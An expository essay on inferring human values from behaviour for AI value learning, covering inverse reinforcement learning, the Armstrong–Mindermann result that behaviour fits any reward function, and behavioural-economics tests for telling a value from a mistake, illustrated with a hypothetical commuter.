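# Separating human values from human irrationality, and whether black-box models reveal the values

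## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

What people do is evidence of what they want. Economists use it to estimate how much travellers would pay for a shorter journey. Engineers use it to build AI systems that act on people's behalf, because nobody has managed to write down everything that people want. But people also act against their own wishes when they forget things, misjudge odds, give in to temptation or keep up habits that no longer serve them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that missing an achievable goal does not show that a person wanted to miss it. Anyone who infers wants from actions must therefore decide which actions express values and which are mistakes.

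### One commuter, two explanations

Suppose a commuter, Ines, can reach her office in 28 minutes by the motorway or 20 minutes by a back road. She takes the motorway every morning.

Four terms describe her case. Her *policy* is a full description of what she would do in every situation: on ordinary mornings, in fog, when she is late, when a passenger suggests the other road. It even covers what she would answer if somebody asked her why she drives the way she does. Her *reward function* is a numerical statement of what she wants, a score for each thing she might do in each situation, and it serves as the formal stand-in for her values. Between the two stands a *planner*, a rule that takes in a reward function and puts out a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give the planner a large job: it "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". A planner and a reward function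 that together yield the observed policy form a *decomposition* of that policy. In symbols, with p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the policy:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the right-hand side, so there is one equation with two unknowns. Here are two ways to solve it for Ines.

In the habit account, she loses one point for every minute on the road and cares about nothing else. Her planner is faulty because she learned the motorway route while the back road was under repair and has never reconsidered. In the straight-road account, she also loses a point a minute, but she gains ten points for a road without sharp bends. The motorway then scores −18 and the back road −20, and her planner picks the higher score. She takes the motorway every morning under both accounts, but they differ on what would help her. A navigation app should send her down the back road if the habit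 account is right, since that would save her eight minutes a day, but the same advice would make her mornings worse if the straight-road account is right.

More observation would not settle which account is right, because either can be revised to fit whatever Ines does. On a day when roadworks stretch the motorway trip to 45 minutes, the straight-road account predicts that she will switch routes, and the habit account predicts that she will sit in the queue. If she sits in the queue, a defender of the straight-road account can raise the bonus for straight roads from ten points to thirty. If she switches, a defender of the habit account can add that habits give way under enough provocation. Such a revision is always available, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

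### Inverse reinforcement learning and noisy rationality

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The programmer supplies the reward function, which is easy for a game like chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), but nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead works out a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Assuming that the behaviour is optimal fixes the planner p in advance. Since the policy π is observed, only the reward function R remains to be found, though several reward functions usually fit.

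The main reason to infer a reward function rather than copy the policy directly is that a reward function can carry over to situations nobody has yet observed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that joins the machine-learning work to a parallel tradition in economics, gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so the historical record could not show how people would behave under a lower tax. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then computed what they would choose under other taxes. The estimated preferences also let them judge whether citizens would be better off, which a record of behaviour alone could not show. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens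 better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

The largest published application so far concerns drivers like Ines. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a model with 360 million adjustable numbers that learns a reward for each stretch of road from the routes travellers took. In Nottingham, the old system had marked a road as private because of a large gate and sent drivers on a detour. Drivers used the road anyway because the gate was almost never closed, and the new model gave it a large positive reward. This was plainly an improvement, because the drivers knew something that the map did not show. The paper's main result is a gain of 16 to 24 per cent in how often the suggested route exactly matches the one people travelled. A system that sends Ines down the motorway scores perfectly on that measure, whichever account of her is true.

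Few researchers assume that people choose perfectly. The usual replacement is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which a person chooses better options more often but makes random errors. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward that a person can expect after taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. The probability of choosing a is then proportional to the exponential of that quantity:

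P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets the amount of noise, with the person picking at random when β = 0 and picking the best option almost every time as β grows. If Ines cares only about minutes and β is 0.25, the back road's eight-minute advantage gives odds of exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, in its favour, so we would expect her to take it on 88 per cent of mornings.

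She never takes it. Under those settings, the chance of twenty motorway mornings in a row is less than one in a billion billion. Even with β at zero, where she would choose at random, the chance is only about one in a million. No setting of β makes the worse option the more likely choice. An algorithm built on noisy rationality will therefore infer that Ines likes the motorway. Random errors average out over many observations, but a *bias*, a systematic departure from what would best serve a person's values, accumulates and is mistaken for a value. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that noisy rationality fits several sets of human data better than its rivals do, but they object that human errors are often systematic in this way.

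Rawat and Rust point out a further ambiguity in the formula. Economists derive it by assuming a person who makes no errors. She adds to each option's value a passing influence that the observer cannot see, such as a wish for a particular view that morning, and then takes the option with the highest total. If these influences follow a certain bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), her choices follow the exponential rule exactly. Some machine-learning researchers use the same rule to describe a person who makes mistakes. The two approaches can compute Q differently when choices have long-term consequences, but they give the same probabilities for a single choice of road. So if Ines took the slower road one morning in eight, the economist would attribute this to a reason the observer cannot see, while the machine-learning researcher would call it a mistake.

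Researchers have built planners with known human quirks, such as impatience about the near future. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most algorithms in use instead assume some form of noisy optimality. Training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs also requires a model, explicit or not, of how people arrive at those judgements. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether the mismatch between people and such a model can be reduced by influencing people to express preferences in a way that fits the model.

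### The easy goal inference problem

More data and computing power may not be enough to solve these problems. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano assumes unlimited computation and access to the complete human policy, a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* and considers it wide open.

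This assumption is extremely generous. Rohin Shah discusses the same idealisation in *What is ambitious value learning?*, where the observer can place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of a whole life, and record what happens. For Ines, that would mean observing every possible morning, including mornings after a past she never had. The observer could predict everything she does, but would still have to decide whether habit or a liking for straight roads explains her behaviour.

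Christiano's reason for caring about so artificial a problem is a practical one. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and match the performance of experts. What interested him was whatever would still be missing at that point. His argument runs as follows:

1. Many important uses of AI call for decisions better than those of the best available humans.
2. A perfectly accurate model of a person, used to choose actions, reproduces that person's decisions and goes no further.
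3. To do better, a system must depart from the human policy somewhere, keeping some of the behaviour and discarding the rest.
4. What tells it where to depart is its model of human mistakes.
5. Predictive accuracy cannot select that model, because accuracy rewards a match with the whole policy, mistakes included.

Hence his conclusion about the model of errors: it "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

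This example shows how badly the fifth step can go wrong. Suppose Ines now takes the motorway on 95 per cent of mornings and the back road on 5 per cent. If we set each road's reward to the logarithm of the frequency with which she takes it, and β to 1, the exponential rule undoes the logarithm and returns exactly 95 and 5 per cent. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial recipe always fits observed behaviour perfectly, but that the reward it produces is generally not the true one. A system that maximised this reward would choose the motorway every morning. If the motorway was a bad habit, the system would mistake the habit for a value and stop taking the back road on the 5 per cent of mornings when she had chosen well.

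In the second step, the claim that imitation "goes no further" is about the quality of each decision. A copy of an expert may still be cheaper and faster than the expert, and a thousand copies can work at once. Christiano's argument also applies only where the reward itself has to come from people. Chess programs that play against themselves surpassed all human players without any model of human blunders, but their programmers could state the reward in a line.

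He also grants that a simple model of errors is close enough to the truth in narrow domains, such as driving from one point to another, and the Nottingham gate supports this. He thinks the approach probably cannot work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, because people's choices there have consequences well beyond any simple domain, and he doubts that describing how people fall short would be any easier than describing their behaviour in full.

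Proposals that seem to do without a model of human mistakes can still contain one. A commenter on Shah's post suggested first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value, and then learning their values only from lives that went that way. Shah replied that this proposal does model mistakes, because it assumes that people may be wrong in anything they do except describing how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most and possibly good enough, but it could still be false. The commenter agreed, saying they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go.

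### Two things called a black box

Discussions of this problem often use the phrase "black box" for two different situations. In one, an observer has *black-box access* to a person and can see the person's circumstances and actions, but not the process that connects them. Perfect black-box access to Ines means knowing her policy, which is exactly what Christiano's table gives. The trouble described so far arises because the policy does not determine the decomposition.

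In the other situation, the box is a large neural network that an engineer has trained to predict what people will do. Unlike the observer of Ines, the engineer can inspect every number inside the box, but its parts aren't labeled with what they represent, so the engineer doesn't know how to interpret them. This is an *opaque model*.

Google's route model has a component called the reward because its designers built one in and fixed the planner that would use it. That label is only as reliable as the designers' assumption about how drivers plan. A network trained only to predict the next turn has no built-in reward component. Something inside it may correspond to what drivers want, or those wants may be mixed with habits and road knowledge in a way that helps prediction but matches no human category.

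The inside of a model that predicts a person's behaviour is evidence beyond the behaviour itself, so it may reveal something about her values even if a proof shows that behaviour alone cannot determine them. But the predictor's parts show only one way of computing her behaviour, and her own mind may work differently, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Even if the predictor does represent her values, extracting them may be hard. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes predictors that in some sense "know" facts that their visible predictions do not reveal, such as that someone has tampered with a camera.

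Two questions remain. The first is what distinguishes a person's values from their mistakes, if their whole policy does not. The second is whether a machine that predicts people very well contains their values in a form that someone could find and read.

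## Tests for telling a value from a mistake

For decades economists avoided having to tell values from mistakes. They said that a person *reveals a preference* for one thing over another when she takes it although she could have had the other, and they counted her as better off with whatever she took. This rule works as long as her choices are consistent, and experimenters kept finding choices that were not. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the two prices do not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

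Researchers have proposed several tests for telling whether a choice reflects a value or a mistake. They check whether a person's choices are consistent, whether better information would change them, whether the person stands by them on reflection, whether they stay the same when the wording or setting changes, and whether they make good use of limited time to think. These tests often give conflicting results, even for a simple choice between two sums of money.

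### Fifty dollars today or sixty next week

Ines, the commuter who never takes the faster back road, can have $50 today or $60 in a week. She takes the $50. She can also have $50 in 364 days or $60 in 371 days, and there she picks the $60. Both times the larger sum is ten dollars more and comes seven days later. A single formula yields both choices:

value = amount / (1 + 0.05 × days)

| Payment | Calculation | Value to Ines today |
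|---|---|---|
| $50 today | 50 / 1 | 50.00 |
| $60 in 7 days | 60 / 1.35 | 44.44 |
| $50 in 364 days | 50 / 19.2 | 2.60 |
| $60 in 371 days | 60 / 19.55 | 3.07 |

Psychologists call this pattern *hyperbolic discounting*. In standard economic theory, people instead discount *exponentially*, by the same percentage for each day of waiting. A week's delay then reduces a reward's value by the same percentage whenever it occurs, so an exponential discounter takes the $50 both times or the $60 both times.

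The formula also implies that Ines will change her mind. She prefers the later $60 until fifteen days before the $50 is due, when she values the two equally. After that she prefers the $50, so on day 364 she will take it, even though she now plans to refuse it.

Whether Ines's bank should offer her a contract, signed today, that commits her to wait for the $60 depends on whether the formula describes a bias or a taste. If the formula describes a bias, the bank should offer the contract. Ines wants more money, with a modest allowance for delay, and the contract protects her from an impulse that would cost her ten dollars. By the formula, she would pay up to 46 cents today for that protection. If the formula describes a taste, she cares a great deal about having money at once, much as other people care about eating their food hot. On day 364 the contract will prevent her from getting what she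 most wants at that point, and she would pay up to $5.56 to get out of it. Her choices are the same whether the hyperbola is in her planner, as a bias, or in her reward function, as a taste.

### Consistency

Under the consistency test, a choice is a mistake if it is *dominated*, meaning another available option was better in some way the person cares about and worse in none. A set of choices also contains a mistake if it is circular, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

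Dominated choices are the easiest mistakes to identify. Some households pay more than they need to for exactly the same electricity because the tariffs are complicated. We can rank the tariffs by price without judging what the household likes. Infante and colleagues, who are sceptical of most claims that people's choices are mistakes, accept that it is reasonable to call this a mistake.

Choices that go in a circle also suggest a mistake, because a trader can exploit them. Suppose Ines holds a promise of $50 on day 364. Today she would pay 46 cents to exchange it for $60 on day 371, and on day 364 she would pay $5.56 to exchange it back. She would end up with the same $50, minus about six dollars in payments. Philosophers call such a scheme a *money pump*. Ines could have avoided the loss by refusing either exchange, so the loss does not show which exchange was the mistake, and it may not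 even show that there was one. A commenter on the blog post *Normative assumptions* observed that anyone who enjoyed making the exchanges could rationally pay for them, as people pay for other things they enjoy. Being safe from money pumps does not show good sense either. Infante and colleagues imagine a person who refuses every exchange, so no trader can exploit her, but no stable ranking of goods explains her behavior.

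Ines's two original choices contain no circle, because the table above ranks the four payments from 50.00 down to 2.60 without contradiction. A circle appears only when somebody asks her again on day 364, and only if "$50 on day 364" counts as the same option whenever she chooses it. The consistency test therefore needs a rule for when two options are the same. It also needs further axioms to classify anything subtler than a dominated option or a circle as a mistake.

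The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example. In the version that Infante and colleagues discuss, a draw from a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize, and a person makes two separate choices:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: certain prize | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice: gamble | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
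| Second choice: likelier prize | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Second choice: larger prize | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people take the certain prize in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option they take. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. *Expected utility theory* scores a gamble by multiplying the worth of each prize by its probability and adding the results. Under this theory, anyone who strictly prefers the certain prize in the first choice should also prefer the likelier prize in the second. The popular combination violates the *sure-thing principle*, the axiom that outcomes common to both options should not affect the choice.

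Yet no option here dominates another, and a person can rank all four without a cycle. She can say that the column matters because it makes the first choice one between certainty and a small risk of getting nothing. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais meant the example as an argument about "the rational man", not as a finding about the mistakes real people make. Anyone who uses expected utility theory to detect mistakes is assuming that Allais was wrong about what is rational.

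### Information

Under the information test, a choice is a mistake if the person would have chosen differently had she known the relevant facts. For example, a two-dollar lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning ten million dollars pays back one dollar on average. A buyer who thinks the chance is one in a thousand, and who stops buying tickets once she learns the true odds, was making a mistake. Another buyer who knows the odds and buys a ticket for a few days of daydreaming is not making a mistake under this test.

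A third kind of buyer knows the odds but acts as if they were better. Economists describe such people with *decision weights*, numbers that replace the true probabilities and usually exaggerate the small ones. Some propose removing the weights from a patient's stated choices before a doctor uses those choices to pick a treatment. Infante and colleagues object that they cannot find the error. Someone who has just heard that a prize has a one per cent chance would presumably say, if asked, that she believes the chance is one per cent. She acts as if she held a false belief, but she has none that information could correct.

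The test can also separate ignorance from irrationality. The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that hyperbolic discounting is exactly right for someone who suspects that a promised payment may fall through but does not know how likely that is. If Ines's best guess at the daily risk is five per cent, and her uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution, then the chance that the promise survives is 1 / (1 + 0.05 × days), which is her formula. On this reading, the bank should offer her a guarantee, and if she then waits for the $60, her impatience was a reasonable response to what she did not know. This reading also predicts that on day 364 she should wait for the $60 without any contract. A promise that has held for almost a year is probably a good one, so she should put the chance that it lasts another week at 98 per cent.

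In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) describe three ways a decision can go wrong: a person may misunderstand her options or their consequences, pursue the wrong objective, or fail to find the option that best serves her objective. They doubt that anyone could prove that a person is pursuing the wrong objective. For example, critics of sugary drinks say that people give their health too little weight. If drinkers have never heard of the risks, or do not realise what diabetes is like, giving them information will reveal the mistake. But if somebody knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, more facts cannot show that she is wrong.

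People who know the facts can still choose wrongly. Bernheim and colleagues asked people to choose between two risk-free payments, each of which they had to calculate by multiplication. The larger payment was always the right choice. They also had people fill in a table of what each option would pay. About a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly. The information test can show that a choice was due to ignorance, provided somebody knows which facts matter to the person, but it doesn't explain the mistakes of people who were well informed.

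### Regret and endorsement on reflection

One test counts a choice as a mistake if the person would reject it after thinking it over calmly. Regret is the everyday version of this test, but someone who loses a sensible bet may regret the outcome without thinking she decided badly. *Normative assumptions* identifies regret about the action itself, as in "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it!", as a reason people regard themselves as partly irrational.

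This test seems most useful for addiction. An addict may know every fact about a drug and buy it with perfect consistency, so the consistency and information tests detect no mistake, yet the addict may also wish not to want it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, takes this case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and argues that a theory of value based on choices alone cannot account for it. Sotala also describes an experiment in which three-year-olds saw a tray with five treats and a tray with two, knowing they would get the treats from the tray they did *not* point at. They often pointed at the five treats anyway. Their choices suggest a preference for fewer treats, which is surely wrong.

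Neuroscience offers some support for dividing the addict's motives. Kent Berridge, whom Sotala cites, distinguishes *wanting*, the urge to get something, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. The two depend on different processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. A person can therefore crave a drug that no longer gives her much pleasure. As a preliminary conjecture, Sotala suggests that things people both want and like should count for more than things they only want, which may be closer to compulsions.

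It would be risky to use liking as the only test. Many people want to finish a marathon or nurse a dying parent, get little pleasure from it, and would be insulted to hear it called a compulsion. Unlike the reluctant addict, they endorse what they are doing. The split between wanting and liking shows that people can want things they don't enjoy, but we still need the person's own view, or somebody else's, to decide which motives count as values.

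Ines's own view may also depend on when we ask her. If she takes the $50 on day 364, she may regret it a week later. If the contract holds her to the $60, she may resent it on day 364 and be glad of it on day 371. To call the early choice a mistake, we have to trust her judgment when she is calm over her judgment when she is tempted. Many people would readily do so, but some would reply that a reward means most when it is close, and that people think about it too abstractly when they plan a year ahead.

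Leonard Savage, the statistician who formulated the sure-thing principle, tried the test on himself. He first gave the popular answers to Allais's problems, which violated his own theory. After rearranging the gambles into numbered tickets, as in the table above, he saw that both choices depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for a ten-to-one chance of $2,500,000. He decided he would not, switched to the likelier prize in the second choice, and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues accept this as reflection, but object that he revised one of his two choices to fit his feelings about a third gamble because he trusted those feelings more. A different train of thought might have led him to revise the first choice instead.

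Experiments on less invested people have given mixed results. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball showed 596 Cornell students the inconsistencies in their answers about imaginary retirement investments, and the students' reconsidered answers fitted almost all the axioms better. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to obey. Among those who endorsed the sure-thing principle and then violated it, 34 per cent changed their choices, 16 per cent dropped the principle and about half left the inconsistency in place. In the 1970s Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people who had violated the principle Savage's argument for it, and gave people who had followed it Allais's argument against it. Violations remained the most common pattern. That study had only 29 subjects and no real money at stake, but in a recent repetition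 with 147 people and real payments, about two in five still violated the principle after the arguments. Of the 60 people given Savage's argument, 32 switched to following the principle, while 31 of the 87 given Allais's switched to violating it.

People do change their minds on reflection, and the direction depends partly on which argument they have just read. A choice that someone keeps after hearing the best case against it probably expresses a value. Whoever arranges the reflection influences how the other choices turn out.

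### Agreement across irrelevant framings

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take a more cautious approach. They split every choice situation into the set of available options and the *ancillary conditions*, meaning features that may affect behaviour but that should not matter to somebody judging the person's welfare. Typical examples are the order of a list, the option marked as the default or a number that somebody has just mentioned. They then define a relation that they write P*:

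x P* y if, in every situation where x and y are both available, the person never chooses y.

When this relation holds, x is better for her than y, but the relation does not rank the two when her choices conflict.

P* never forms a cycle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c and c above a, and a person had to choose from all three. She could not choose b because a is available, and for the same reason she could not choose c or a. But she has to choose something, so no such cycle exists. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that among all relations that never rank an available option above the one a person chose, P* makes the most distinctions.

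P* handles anchoring well. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that many dollars for various goods, and then name the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, against $16 from those in the bottom fifth. Later experiments with the same procedure found much weaker effects, but the example shows how P* works. Suppose the digits alone could move one student's limit anywhere between $16 and $56. Whatever her digits, she prefers the keyboard to $10 and $60 to the keyboard, so P* ranks those pairs. It doesn't rank the keyboard against amounts between $16 and $56, which seems right, since there is no reason to think either the high or the low limit reveals what the keyboard is really worth to her.

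The approach depends on deciding which features are irrelevant. *Normative assumptions* illustrates this by varying the anchoring experiment. In one version, the random number is replaced by a seller who insults some customers and compliments others, and people will probably offer less after an insult. In another, the whole exchange is also broadcast to the world. The post calls the response to a random number a bias and the response to a public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. The behaviour has the same form each time, but our opinion about what people may reasonably care about changes. The post concludes that rationality is "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter".

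Bernheim and Rangel separate the option from the conditions of choice by supposing that somebody else decides on the person's behalf. Anything that affects only her experience, such as the colour of a car, stays the same and belongs to the option. They treat anything that concerns the act of choosing as ancillary, because it changes with the chooser. By that standard, the date on which Ines decides is ancillary. She picks the $60 when she decides a year ahead and the $50 when she decides on the day, so P* does not rank them, and the bank cannot use it to answer its question about the contract.

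P* can fail to rank two payments even when one is far larger than the other. Economists often use a simpler model of impatience in which everything that is not immediate loses a fixed share of its value, say 20 per cent. This model reproduces Ines's choices. She prefers $50 today to $60 next week, because the $60 is worth only $48 to her now, but a year ahead both payments lose the same share, so she prefers the $60. Bernheim and Rangel work out P* for this model when every conceivable sequence of decisions counts. One such sequence would tempt her every week to trade the later payment for a smaller, slightly earlier one, losing 20 per cent each time. If her satisfaction is proportional to the money, a payment due in 53 weeks would have to exceed five million dollars before P* ranked it above $50 due in 52 weeks. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with short periods the criterion may be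 useful only for short-term problems.

An analyst can sharpen the criterion, P*, by discarding choices that a person made while confused or manipulated. But the analyst then needs another way to recognise confusion, which brings back the information test or the verdict of reflection. If the analyst discards nothing, P* finds the part of a person's behaviour that nobody needs to argue about, provided people agree on which features are irrelevant.

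### Resource rationality

Thinking takes time and effort, so it would be foolish to spend an hour saving ten cents. *Resource rationality*, an approach associated with the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, judges a way of deciding by what it achieves minus what it costs to run:

best strategy = the available strategy with the highest (expected benefit − cost of thinking)

An apparent bias is not a mistake if it comes from the best strategy. Suppose a shopper prices a keyboard by starting from a number already in her head and moving towards the price she would settle on if she could think forever. She starts $32 too low, and each round of thought halves the gap. She loses one point for every dollar of remaining error and three points for every round. With no thought she loses 32 points, and after one, two, three and four rounds she loses 19, 14, 13 and 14. She does best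 to stop after three rounds, when her price is still $4 too low, so an observer will find her biased towards her starting number.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this account of anchoring in estimation tasks. As it predicts, people adjusted further when the penalty for errors was higher, and less when the penalty for taking time was higher. The account is weaker on the social security digits, because it explains why people stop adjusting early but not why they start from those digits.

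Bernheim and colleagues call a choice *improvable* if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently. An optimal shortcut is not a mistake, but the choice it produces may still be improvable. Someone who thinks faster than the shopper, or who has already done the sums for a thousand other shoppers, should pay what the keyboard is worth to her rather than copy her $4 error.

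To use the test, though, we must already know what the shopper wants and how large a penalty thinking carries for her. If the penalty were more than sixteen points per round, her best strategy would be never to adjust, and an observer who can set the penalty freely can justify nearly any behavior. We can use the test to judge whether a bias was worth the thinking it saved only after somebody has specified the values, so we cannot learn the values from it.

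Evidence about mental effort can still bear on Ines. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) gave people tasks that required calculations similar to those in a choice about delayed money but involved no delay. The hyperbolic pattern appeared almost unchanged. A preference for early money cannot explain the pattern in these tasks, so at least part of it seems to come from difficulty with the calculations. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

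This favours the bias reading of Ines's formula, but similar reasoning had problems when Bernheim and colleagues applied it to risk. Their subjects chose a sure sum over a gamble of about the same average value 76 per cent of the time. In parallel tasks without any risk, they chose the matching option 64 per cent of the time, although it was the better one in only half of the tasks. Caution about gambles therefore looks like a mistake by the logic of *Complexity and Time*. The subjects' confidence suggested the opposite, since those who felt unsure took the safe option only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the others. Neither result was strong evidence, because much of the resemblance between the two kinds of task came from people who mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones, and many of those who reported low confidence meant only that a gamble might turn out badly.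 The tasks that involve no delay are worth checking for the same confusion.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think that most of this work rests on a false picture of people. They criticize *preference purification*, which means working out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treating the result as what she really wants. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the idea famous by arguing for "nudges", small changes in how options appear that steer people towards better choices. They describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues say this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology.

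They test the assumption with a man called Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit stands at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but knows everything in print and has flawless reasoning and self-control. Would the position of the cake still affect him? Their argument runs as follows:

1. Purification gives an answer about Joe only if removing his limitations leaves a preference that does not depend on the display.
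2. SuperReasoner has none of Joe's limitations and all of his feelings, including the inclination towards whatever is at the front.
3. He knows exactly how the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but reasoning may not settle how to weigh one against the other.
4. If it does not, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination.
5. His choice can therefore depend on the display, and Joe may have no hidden preference to recover.

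The argument depends mostly on its third step. An opponent might insist that a rational person must rank all her options, in which case SuperReasoner could invent a preference to fill the gap. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe did not already have a preference that an imaginary being arbitrarily invented. Their argument is convincing for cake and fruit but much weaker for the expensive electricity tariff, because any version of the household that understood the prices would pay less. They make an exception for that kind of case themselves.

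Bernheim and Rangel defend behavioural welfare economics by saying that their criterion defines welfare directly by what people choose, so they are not looking for hidden objectives. That is a good defence of P* in its pure form. Infante and colleagues respond that P* becomes purification once an analyst discards choices made with impaired judgement. They had counted the philosopher Daniel Hausman among the supporters of purification, but he wrote a critical reply to their paper, and in *‘On the Econ within’* they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach.

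Another defence keeps the purified preferences but drops the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (roughly, whether a person reasons well) from structural rationality (roughly, whether her attitudes fit together). Purification can then aim at preferences that fit together, without assuming that a better reasoner inside her produced them. This removes the psychological implausibility but does not make the answer unique, since Savage could have made his choices fit together by revising either one.

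Sugden's alternative is to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, without asking what lies behind people's choices. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that this alternative also has limitations. More opportunities do not help an unconscious patient, for whom somebody else has to choose. Infante and colleagues suggest that a doctor could *regularise* the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers by adjusting them to fit expected utility theory, without claiming to have discovered what the patient truly preferred. The doctor would then be responsible for the choice of theory, since a different theory could lead to a different treatment from the same answers.

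## Why behaviour alone fits every set of values

Each of these tests needed a judgement that the person's choices did not supply, such as which features of a decision are irrelevant. This is because, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that produces π from R. The proof is that a planner that returns π for every reward function also returns π for R.

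This planner puts Ines, the commuter, on the motorway whether she wants a short drive, a straight road or a crash, because its output does not depend on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call it the *indifferent* planner. It gives a *degenerate decomposition*, one that explains the policy entirely by the planner or entirely by the reward function.

The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. This is true by definition, but it means that observing a policy rules out the planners that never produce it and no reward functions.

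Counting every planner in a small case shows that the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour does not depend on the indifferent planner. This matters because nobody thinks a real mind works like that planner, so a proof that uses it can look like a trick.

### Sixty-four planners

Suppose Ines faces only two situations. On ordinary mornings the motorway takes 28 minutes, and when there are roadworks it takes 45. The back road always takes 20. With two situations and two roads, she has four possible policies. We observe that she takes the motorway on ordinary mornings and the back road during roadworks, and we consider three things she might want:

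| Reward function | Ordinary: motorway / back road | Roadworks: motorway / back road | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (−1 a minute) | −28 / −20 | −45 / −20 | Back road always |
| Straight road (−1 a minute, +10 for no sharp bends) | −18 / −20 | −35 / −20 | Motorway, except during roadworks |
| Long drive (+1 a minute) | 28 / 20 | 45 / 20 | Motorway always |

A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the three reward functions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. Of these, 4 × 4 = 16 turn a wish for speed into the policy we observed, because that fixes one assignment and leaves the other two free. The count is also 16 for a wish for the straight road and for a wish for the long drive.

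Suppose we start out thinking all 64 planners equally likely, whatever Ines wants. Under each reward function, 16 of the 64 produce her actual policy, so the chance of seeing it is one in four. Bayes' rule multiplies our probability for each reward function by the same quarter and rescales the results to add up to one, which leaves our probabilities unchanged. If we were 60 per cent sure that she wanted speed, we still are. We have learned only about her planner, by ruling out the 27 that never produce this policy.

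We can learn what Ines wants only if we consider some planners more likely than others. Suppose we assign probability 1/2 to the planner that always picks the higher-scoring road, and spread the other 1/2 evenly over all 64 planners. The observed policy is the best one for somebody who likes straight roads, so its probability rises to 5/8 under that reward function, compared with 1/8 under each of the other reward functions. If we initially considered all the reward functions equally likely, we are now 71 per cent sure that Ines likes straight roads.

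But we could have given that half to a habit planner, which stays on the motorway unless the motorway scores more than 20 points worse. With a wish for speed, this planner stays when the motorway is 8 points worse and leaves when it is 25 points worse, exactly as Ines does. With either of the other reward functions, it never leaves the motorway. We would then be 71 per cent sure that she wants speed, and would tell her to change her route on ordinary mornings. Armstrong and Mindermann express the point as a formula:

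P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p

The left side cannot be calculated until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. They call this kind of belief a *normative assumption*, meaning a belief about what counts as a value or a mistake that observation cannot supply.

### Ambiguities that more observation can cure

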